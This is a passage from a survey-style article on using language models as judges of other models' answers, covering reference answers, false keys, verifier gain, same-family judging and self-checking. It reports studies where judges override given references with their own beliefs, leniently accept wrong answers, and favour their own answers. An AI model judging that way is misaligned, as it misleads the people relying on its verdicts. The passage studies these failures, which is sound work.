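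A small judge with a good reference can therefore beat a large one without it. Qwen2.5-7B with expert references scored 0.54 on questions it could answer itself and 0.56 on the rest, while GPT-4o with references it had written itself scored 0.52 and 0.13. The comparison is not quite even, because the two models failed on different questions. GPT-4o got 68% of BFF-Bench right, against 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges had to pick the correct one of two answers, GPT-4o with its own references did better than Qwen2.5-7B with expert references on questions that each could answer (0.86 against 0.78) but much worse on the rest (0.16 against 0.63).

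These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of expert references, because the annotators could also see them while marking. References written by a model can help too. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges was 0.69 when they were given the expert's answer, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answer and 0.46 when given neither. A person can therefore get most of the benefit by checking a model's answers instead of writing references. That person is still supplying labels, and the errors in MT-Bench's references suggest that skipping the check would be unwise.

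### What judges accept when the key is missing

In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) ran a similar comparison in three languages. They first tested how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Without the reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding it flipped up to 85% of verdicts in some settings.

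That 85% is the top of a range, and the flip rate depends heavily on the solver. If 85% of a solver's answers were wrong, a judge that accepted every answer without a key would flip 85% of its verdicts when given a perfect one. Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the verdicts with human marks and found that the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to those marks. They recommend judging a sample with references before relying on a judge without them.

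The solar-cell study reports the two error rates separately. Han and colleagues computed the answers to 755 questions from a database of 45,441 device records, so their answer key did not depend on human markers. Qwen3-14B answered each question under six set-ups: from memory, with each of four kinds of text search, and with text search plus database queries. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted, then the percentage of correct answers it rejected.

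| Judge | With the key | With retrieved passages and query logs | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 / 7.3 | 25.6 / 44.5 | 58.0 / 22.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 40.9 | 45.7 / 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1 / 2.3 | 8.9 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 30.7 |

Without the reference answer or retrieved passages, Qwen3-14B had a balanced accuracy of about 57% and Qwen3-8B about 60%. Always replying "wrong" would have matched the true labels 80% of the time, far more often than either judge did. The passages helped the small judges somewhat, but Qwen3-8B also became much more likely to reject correct answers.

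This test is very hard because some questions ask for a median over many published devices, which no judge could know from memory or find in the passages it received, of which there were at most eight. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, also rejected almost a third of the correct answers without the key. The results provide little evidence about school arithmetic, but they are a reason for caution in specialised numerical work.

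These results also suggest that a lenient judge may need the answer key to rank systems correctly. The 8-billion-parameter judge used by Luo and colleagues kept the ranking intact, but it had the key. Without the key, both Qwen3 judges gave first place to the set-up that answered from memory, although it was the worst of the six and got only 4.2% of the questions right. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that set-up's wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9%. One likely reason is that Qwen3-14B also wrote the answers, and what it answers from memory is roughly what the same model, or a smaller relative, would find believable as a judge.

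### False references

Supplying a false reference tests whether a judge compares the answer with the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four factual datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false reference. They instructed the judge to grade against whatever reference it received, so the right verdict was "correct" if the answer matched that reference and "incorrect" otherwise, even when the reference was absurd.

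In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, "Bing Russell" replaced "Shere Khan" as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 invented a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what makes up Iceland. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the true reference and then with the false one. NQ-Open contains general factual questions, and SciQ contains science questions.

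| Judge | NQ-Open, plausible swap | NQ-Open, random swap | SciQ, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 → 91.8 | 98.2 → 74.5 | 99.1 → 54.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 96.9 → 95.0 | 98.1 → 83.5 | 98.3 → 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2 → 95.1 | 98.0 → 74.3 | 99.5 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 → 77.6 | 95.6 → 64.8 | 92.2 → 44.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.7 → 89.9 | 98.5 → 69.7 | 98.6 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.6 → 86.4 | 93.9 → 69.8 | 92.7 → 35.1 |
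| GPT-5 | 99.5 → 98.3 | 98.4 → 95.7 | 97.6 → 95.3 |

Small judges were not consistently worse than large ones. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B followed a false reference answer slightly better than larger models in the same families, perhaps because their prior knowledge was weaker. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little more accuracy than the 70-billion-parameter one. GPT-5 was barely affected, so the problem is not inherent to language models.

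Judges with similar scores can make opposite mistakes. After a random swap of the reference answers on SciQ, Qwen2.5-7B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B both scored just under 60%. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 96% of the true answers, which no longer matched the reference, but it accepted only 18% of the answers that matched the false reference. It seems to have required an answer both to match the reference and to be believable. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted 93% of the answers that matched the false reference, but it also accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted it.

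Lee and colleagues tested whether the loss of accuracy came from references that conflicted with the judges' own answers. They took questions where a judge's answer differed from the dataset's and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions well enough when the reference matched their own answers.

This matters when facts change after a judge's training. If the key names a new office-holder but the judge's training data named the old one, the judge may mark an up-to-date answer wrong even though it matches the key. Real updates, however, look more like plausible swaps than random ones, since the new office-holder is usually a credible candidate. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.3 points each under plausible swaps, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.6. The losses were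 also smaller for fast-changing facts than for stable ones. The danger is probably greater when a long-settled fact suddenly changes or a test deliberately uses invented facts. When the key is out of date, a judge that ignores it may be factually correct, though this experiment would count its verdict as an error.

Lee and colleagues tried better instructions only on GPT-4o, and these helped only partly. Telling the model to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss after random swaps on NQ-Open from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step raised that loss from 37.3 to 40.3 but lowered the loss after plausible swaps from 13.0 to 8.1. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the reasoning traces behind new errors after random swaps, and in every one the model had overridden the reference with its own beliefs.

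Their data also show that some small models have trouble comparing an answer even with a correct reference. When given the true answer, Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 36% of the plausible wrong answers on NQ-Open and 54% on SciQ, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 4% and 12%.

In other experiments, judges followed false references too readily. Krumdick and colleagues put a mistake into their experts' answers without changing the style. With these as references, agreement with the human marks fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference, mainly because the judges rejected correct answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same behaviour in physics marking by much larger models, including versions of Gemini and Claude. Given a false solution, these models sometimes awarded almost no marks to a correct student answer.

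The two sets of results are consistent if judges reject a false reference answer only when they can detect the error. Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is obviously wrong, but a slip in a lease calculation or a physics derivation is easy to miss. The studies also define a judge's errors differently, with Lee and colleagues counting departures from the key and Krumdick and colleagues counting departures from the truth. For ordinary benchmark scoring, subtle mistakes in the key are more worrying, because a small judge is unlikely to detect them and will penalise every solver that got the question right.

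### Judges that write their own reference

A cheaper alternative to an expert's answer is to have the judge solve the question and use its own solution as the reference. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) gives a simple model that shows why this ties judging to solving. Suppose a judge has probability c of solving a question with k possible answers, independently of the solver's answer, and that its mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options. If it accepts only answers that match its own, then

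true positive rate = c

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions would accept 60% of correct answers and about 13% of wrong ones. A judge that guesses (c = 0.25) would accept a quarter of each, so its verdicts would carry no information. This model leaves out cases where a quick check is enough, such as noticing wrong units, so it may underestimate judges' accuracy in those cases.

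A weak judge of this kind would be too strict, but the small judges in JudgeBoard mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. That suggests they were swayed by the answer in the prompt and did not work out their own solution. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, also found this leniency in all 11 judges they tested. The share of answers marked correct exceeded the share that were correct by about 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and about 16 for Gemma 3 12B.

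Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the question-level correlation between solving correctly and judging correctly by an average of 0.35, after controlling for whether the solver was right. Someone choosing a judge could then compare how well the candidates solve the task, which is often easier to measure than how well they judge. But a stronger correlation does not necessarily mean better judging, because it also means that the judge's errors are concentrated on the questions it cannot solve.

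In Krumdick and colleagues' results, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B judged better with their own solutions only on questions they could answer. When Phi-4 had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, using its own solution raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.88 on questions it could answer but left kappa at −0.08 on those it could not. For Qwen2.5-7B, kappa rose only from 0.65 to 0.69 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.21 to 0.14 on the others.

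A stricter version makes the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the solver's, and accepts the solver's answer only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an experiment by Zhou in which this cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%. The share was still 71.9% when the judge was asked to reason step by step with the solver's answer in view. Gozel also examined 24 relevant default judge set-ups in popular evaluation software. None used the stricter method, and nine used the step-by-step instruction.

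Gozel tested the method on small programming tasks. One model wrote batches of programs, a judge and a set of visible tests scored them, and the best two programs seeded the next batch. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. In a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution before scoring, the number fell to zero both times.

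On a second task, parsing durations, committing first increased the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, and the search rewarded programs that did the same. In one run, the final programs scored 0.99 but passed two thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution.

To predict such failures, Gozel had each judge attempt the tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. Neither solved the duration task. A smaller judge can therefore be the better choice for a particular task, although neither of these is a small open model. Claude Opus 4.8's success on the interval task may also have been partly luck, because the solution it committed to happened to be correct. The check costs pennies, but it needs trusted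 hidden tests, which are a kind of label.

### References that are incomplete or one of many

The benefit of a reference answer depends on how completely it defines what is correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small judge, Kev-4B, which scored 88.0% on JudgeBench with a reference answer. On a test of following precise instructions, the same judge scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist of requirements. Many different responses can satisfy an instruction such as "write three sentences without the letter e", so a good response need not resemble the reference.

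*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also found that references help when only one answer is acceptable. On 500 pairs, a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background knowledge about the question and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage arose because the correct answers under review repeated it, which made matches easier to spot than they would be among freely worded answers. With summaries, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when it had the reference, although under one of the two scoring methods the increase was small enough to be chance.

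A factual question can have more correct answers than its reference answer lists. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges given only the reference answer wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Differences in wording can also cause errors. In *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, Gemma-3-12B struggled to recognise equivalent answers, such as a date in numerals and the same date in words. With references like these, a match is good evidence that an answer is right, but an answer that doesn't match should be checked against another source of facts before it is marked wrong.

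## Experiments that pair many solvers with many judges

A judge that works without the answer key may catch one solver's mistakes and miss another's. JudgeBoard and SLMJury each drew their answers from only two solvers, which is too few to show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the solver. Two other studies from 2025 used many more models and had them judge one another's answers without the key.

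### Two grids of solvers and judges

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used the same 15 models as solvers and judges, giving 225 pairings. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Every model answered every question 64 times, and the share of right answers, averaged over the 15 models, measured how easy the question was. The judges then received eight answers per question from each solver, four right and four wrong where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before each verdict.

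Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, asked whether it matters if a solver and its judge are related. They used 37 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from seven families (series of related models, such as Qwen2.5). Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text, and 21 had been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Six of the nine benchmarks covered school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME) or knowledge and common sense (GPQA, CommonsenseQA and two parts of MMLU). The other three were generated puzzles: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

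In both studies the judges had no special training, reference answers or calibration labels. The researchers used the answer keys only to score the verdicts.

### Hard questions and rejected right answers

Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier questions, in every model family and all three subject areas. The share of wrong answers judges rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty.

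The likely reason is that a judge often solves the question itself and compares the results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up the same if Bob returns a ball of the colour he received, and two of his six balls have that colour, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, decided that only one particular ball would do, arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. (Even on that reading, the answer would be 1/6.)

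To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues sampled GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and used GPT-4.1-mini to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's working. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake, and mistakes were less common on easier problems. This supports the explanation but leaves about 60% of the false rejections on hard problems unexplained. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

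More support comes from hard questions with few answer options, on which judges did worse than guessing. The simple model in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, in which a judge solves a question with probability c and accepts only matching answers, predicts this. With k options, its balanced accuracy is

½ × [c + 1 − (1 − c) / (k − 1)]

A judge that gets every three-option question wrong rejects all the correct answers and only half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options it would reach 44%, much closer to the 50% expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues saw below-chance results only in their language reasoning set, which includes three-option questions, and they give the same explanation.

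Calculating difficulty from the share of right answers requires labels, so Zhou and colleagues tried a substitute that doesn't. They drew eight answers to each question from Qwen2.5-3B and measured disagreement as the entropy of these answers divided by its maximum, log 8. The score is 0 if all eight answers agree, 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1 if all eight differ. The main trends stayed the same with this measure. An operator could use the score to flag questions on which a judge's rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, although a question will look easy if the small model makes the same mistake eight times.

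### Why strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't due to the stronger solver failing on different problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subject areas. Judges accepted correct answers only slightly more often when they came from strong solvers.

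Weak solvers tend to make errors that are visible in the text. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes at random get an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1 instead of 13/18. A judge can catch this contradiction without solving the problem. In a strong solver's answer, an early oversight such as a missed case is more likely to lead to a consistent but wrong conclusion. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers, and these were less common in answers from stronger solvers.

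The solver's strength may not fully explain the fall from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and the judge may share some of the solver's tendencies. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. When the key is wrong, a strong solver's correct answer is marked wrong, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the answers that their first grading program had marked wrong, but against the same key.

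*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same pattern when the "judge" was a fixed set of tests for computer programs. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. Fluent writing can't affect test results, so strong solvers' errors must be harder to detect for other reasons too.

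Some of the effect is easier to correct when a judge returns a score. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B using 19 reward models, which score answers and are widely used in training. With the same cut-off for both solvers, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the larger one. The larger solver's answers scored higher overall, whether they were right or wrong. When Iyengar set a separate cut-off for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the larger solver's wrong answers, about what chance would give.

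If an operator tests a small judge once and later switches to a better solver, the judge may miss a much larger share of the remaining errors. A judge that replies only "correct" or "wrong" has no cut-off to adjust in response. Even when a judge has one, adjusting it takes labelled answers from each new solver.

### Verifier gain

A judge's error rates don't directly show how much it would improve a solver's answers. Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time. One judge accepts every answer, and another accepts 75% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

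| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Strict judge | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |

Both judges are right on 80 of the 100 answers, but only the strict one is useful as a filter. Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain to capture this difference. If p is the solver's accuracy, TPR the judge's true positive rate and TNR its true negative rate, then

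gain = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)] − p

The fraction is the judge's precision. It is also the accuracy that a system would approach if it kept asking the solver for new answers until the judge accepted one. To see why, let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and let s be the chance that it is accepted at all. The system can succeed on the first attempt, on the second after one rejection, on the third after two, and so on. Its total chance of success is

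a + a(1 − s) + a(1 − s)² + … = a / s

which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For the strict judge, a and s are both 0.6. If the system returns its last attempt when it runs out of tries, its accuracy is 80% with one attempt, 92% with two and 97% with three. With the always-yes judge, it returns the first answer every time and stays at 80%.

Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain by resampling up to ten times with 144 pairs of solvers and judges. It predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

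A large gain is useful only if the solver can try again. In Iyengar's software repair example, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of the issues with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through a judge lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no other attempts to replace them.

The formula can also be too optimistic when questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a solver always answers half of the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong. A judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 50 correct and 5 wrong, for a precision of 91% and a predicted gain of 41 points. But resampling would not improve accuracy, because the solver never produces a correct answer to the second half of the questions. An operator who withholds rejected answers can still rely on the 91%, since that is how often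 an accepted answer is right.

Real solvers fall between these extremes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers MATH problems correctly 27% of the time on average. Iyengar reports that ten attempts include a right answer for 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Zhou and colleagues avoid this issue by calculating precision for each problem before averaging.

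The formula also implies that the drop in Qwen2.5-72B's true negative rate could remove most of the gain. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers. The gain is 17 points if the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, but 3 points if it rejects 17% of them.

With a good judge, a modest solver can come close to a better one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points without a judge, but by only 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time on these problems, and the same filter raised its accuracy to only 95.4%. Very weak solvers also gained less than middling ones, because GPT-4o accepted fewer of their correct answers.

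### When a more capable judge is worth having

Bi and colleagues found in JudgeBoard that models that solve problems well also tend to judge answers well. Zhou and colleagues found that the strength of this link depends on the difficulty of the problems. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. A user choosing a judge for such problems could reasonably pick the best solver.

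On harder problems, better solving ability did little to improve judging. Among problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. A model that can solve a problem can still miss a subtle error in another model's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their judging scores differed by about 10 points.

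A small judge can therefore match a large one in some conditions. Qwen2.5-7B improved the mathematics solvers about as much as GPT-4o did on the easiest and hardest problems, and on answers from strong solvers. However, neither judge helped much in these conditions, with gains of about 10 points at most. Easy problems left few errors to remove, and both judges were unreliable on the hardest problems. In the language reasoning set, Qwen2.5-7B rejected a larger share of the strongest solver's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but both rejected less than half. GPT-4o was clearly better on problems of medium difficulty with weaker solvers, where judging was most useful.

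A user would therefore save money by choosing the small judge in the cases where using no judge would do little harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the two judges' balanced accuracy on a sample, which must be labeled, and choosing the small one if the difference is slight.

Newer models show a similar gap. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading commercial models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B filled a gap in a proof with its own argument and then accepted the proof.

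Better instructions closed much of this gap. Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for prompts that directed the judge to different kinds of error. The system judged each proof 12 times and accepted it if at least eight verdicts were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, level with or above the commercial models. But the search relied on several hundred labelled proofs, and even the smallest model tested had 20 billion parameters. The results also may not carry over to judging final answers, where a judge can work out its own answer and compare the two, because a proof has no single number to compare.

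### Judges from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues found that a judge helps least when it grades its own answers, slightly more when it grades those of other models in its family, and most with those of other families. As models became better solvers, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues advise choosing a judge that "thinks differently" from the solver.

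The averages may exaggerate the effect of model family. A strong model that judges its own answers is judging a strong solver, whereas the solvers it judges from other families vary in strength and many are much weaker. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone would make the strong model's own errors harder to catch. A strong solver also has less room to improve, since one that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if no model favoured answers like its own.

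Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The more similar a solver and a judge were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and across families. Gain also fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear relationship.

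This is still a correlation. Two strong reasoning models may write similar solutions because both are strong, and the solver's strength could then explain the judge's errors. The family labels are also rough. The "DeepSeek" models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, and Lu and colleagues count base and trained versions of the same model as different families.

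*Verification Mirage* (2026) paired several solvers and judges on questions about medical images and adjusted for differences among judges, solvers and datasets. Judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. They sometimes favoured their own correct answers too, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones. This is better evidence of a real self-judging effect than Lu and colleagues' averages, though the task is quite different from judging text.

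In an experiment in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), a judge rewrote a competitor's answer in its own words, then chose between that version and its own answer. It favoured its own answer more than it did without the rewriting, even though the rewriting removed the difference in style. The paper concludes that once style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge prefers the one it agrees with. If so, disguising who wrote an answer won't make a model a safe judge of its own mistakes.

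Some recent tests found little or no penalty when models judged their own answers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families answered questions from documents and then judged one another's answers. Some answers repeated a planted false claim, and the table shows the percentage of these that each judge flagged.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
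|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

The solver's behaviour seems to matter more here than whether solver and judge are the same model. GPT caught the fewest errors in its own answers (first row), which could look like leniency towards itself, but Grok also caught the fewest in GPT's answers, and Gemini caught the most in its own. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) also found no sign that models reject valid corrections to their own drafts more often than other models do, though its test was too small to rule out an effect of up to about 13 points.

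A different model may also help simply because it is better. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a fresh session of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different developer than Claude, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. So for small judges, being different from the solver may not make up for being weaker.

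*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2 judging its own answers with a panel of models from other families. Choosing the answer the panel agreed on worked better on all seven benchmarks. This comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the panel also used several judges instead of one. Different judges on a panel also often make the same mistakes, a weakness seen in SLMJury.

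### What reasoning training changes

Lu and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with versions trained to reason. This training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models, especially Qwen3, better at judging answers from other families. When the models judged their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and verifier gain fell.

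The improvement in judging other families is easier to interpret than the change in self-judging, because the solvers stayed almost the same and mainly the judge changed. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to follow instructions, since base models often struggle with the question-and-answer format. In self-judging, training changed both the solver and the judge. An improved solver makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, so a lower gain doesn't prove that the model became more biased.

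Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do some of the judge's checking while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases show that the models often stop to reconsider, but not that they find errors when they do. Direct tests are needed to determine whether current small models benefit from a separate check of their own answers.

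Judges that reason at length still have difficulty with strong solvers. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as judges with their reasoning modes switched on. Unlike the non-reasoning judges, both caught more errors on easy questions than on hard ones, but they still rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the solvers improved. Qwen2.5-72B showed the same decline when told to solve the problem first. Making the judge commit to its own answer first, as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), may work better than a prompt that only asks for a solution.

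### Why logic and mathematics gain more than factual recall

In Lu and colleagues' study, verifier gains were highest for Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME, and lower for matrix multiplication and the tests of knowledge and common sense. Checking a Sudoku or 3SAT answer is much easier than finding one. For 3SAT, a judge only has to substitute the proposed values and confirm that every part of the formula has at least one true term. Checking a matrix product, however, means repeating most of the multiplication.

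GSM8K and AIME don't have such a convenient check, but a judge can examine their solutions step by step. A factual answer gives the judge less to examine, so the judge needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

The format of the tests may account for some of the difference. The tests of knowledge and common sense are all multiple-choice, while the mathematics and puzzles have open answers. Suppose a solver and a judge each get 60% of the questions right, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. With four options, the two will sometimes choose the same wrong one by chance, so precision is about 87%, a gain of 27 points. If the answer could be any number, chance matches would be rare and the gain would be close to 40 points. But format can't explain all of the difference, because matrix multiplication has open answers and still showed a low gain.

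A check that is easy in theory can also be too hard for a small model. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tested models on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Some models improved their accuracy by 50% to 300% by checking their own solutions, but smaller ones did not benefit. The paper suggests that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to apply the rules and had probably seen far less Sudoku checking than mathematics checking in training.

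Models can sometimes judge answers to factual questions too. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it. With more training they could usually do both, although the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini never fully managed this. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to name the cure but kept more of the ability to recognise it.

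A small judge may therefore be useful for facts that it has seen too rarely to recall. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answers for little-known facts, and could do both for well-known ones. For facts in between, they could recognise answers that they couldn't recall. These tests used false candidates that the researchers had prepared, but a solver's own wrong guesses might be harder to reject.

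Facts that change cause another problem. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some questions about invented facts and continued training the models. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when judging. If the same happens with real facts, a judge may correctly name the current holder of an office and still mark the previous holder correct.

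## Tests of small models checking and training on their own answers

Some researchers have a small model check its own answers, then revise them or train on the results. They measure whether its final answers improve, rather than only scoring its verdicts.

### Self-checking on school mathematics

Kim's *SIEVE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families, with 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, on GSM8K word problems and HumanEval programming tasks. It compared four conditions: no checking, simple self-checking, self-checking in a role separate from the solver's, and judging by a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

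Simple self-checking did not improve any model's GSM8K score, and it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 15.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B had smaller losses, which could be due to chance because their confidence intervals overlapped the baseline. Gemma models' gains on HumanEval could also be due to chance. Only models at the small end of the range had losses clearly different from zero. Yan, Lin and colleagues had similarly found in *Entrospect* that the usual routine of reflecting and revising does not reliably improve the answers of models with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

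### How a wrong verdict becomes a wrong answer

Self-checking can lower accuracy because a model that rejects its own correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, so it has four times as many correct answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. As a judge, it rejects 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 12 of its 80 correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. It then revises the 27 rejected answers, which corrects 5 of the wrong ones and makes 9 of the correct ones wrong. Its score falls to 76, even though it is a fairly good judge.

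Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a general formula for this effect. If p is the solver's accuracy, and TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × TNR × r − p × (1 − TPR) × d

Here r is the share of rejected wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of rejected correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises only if

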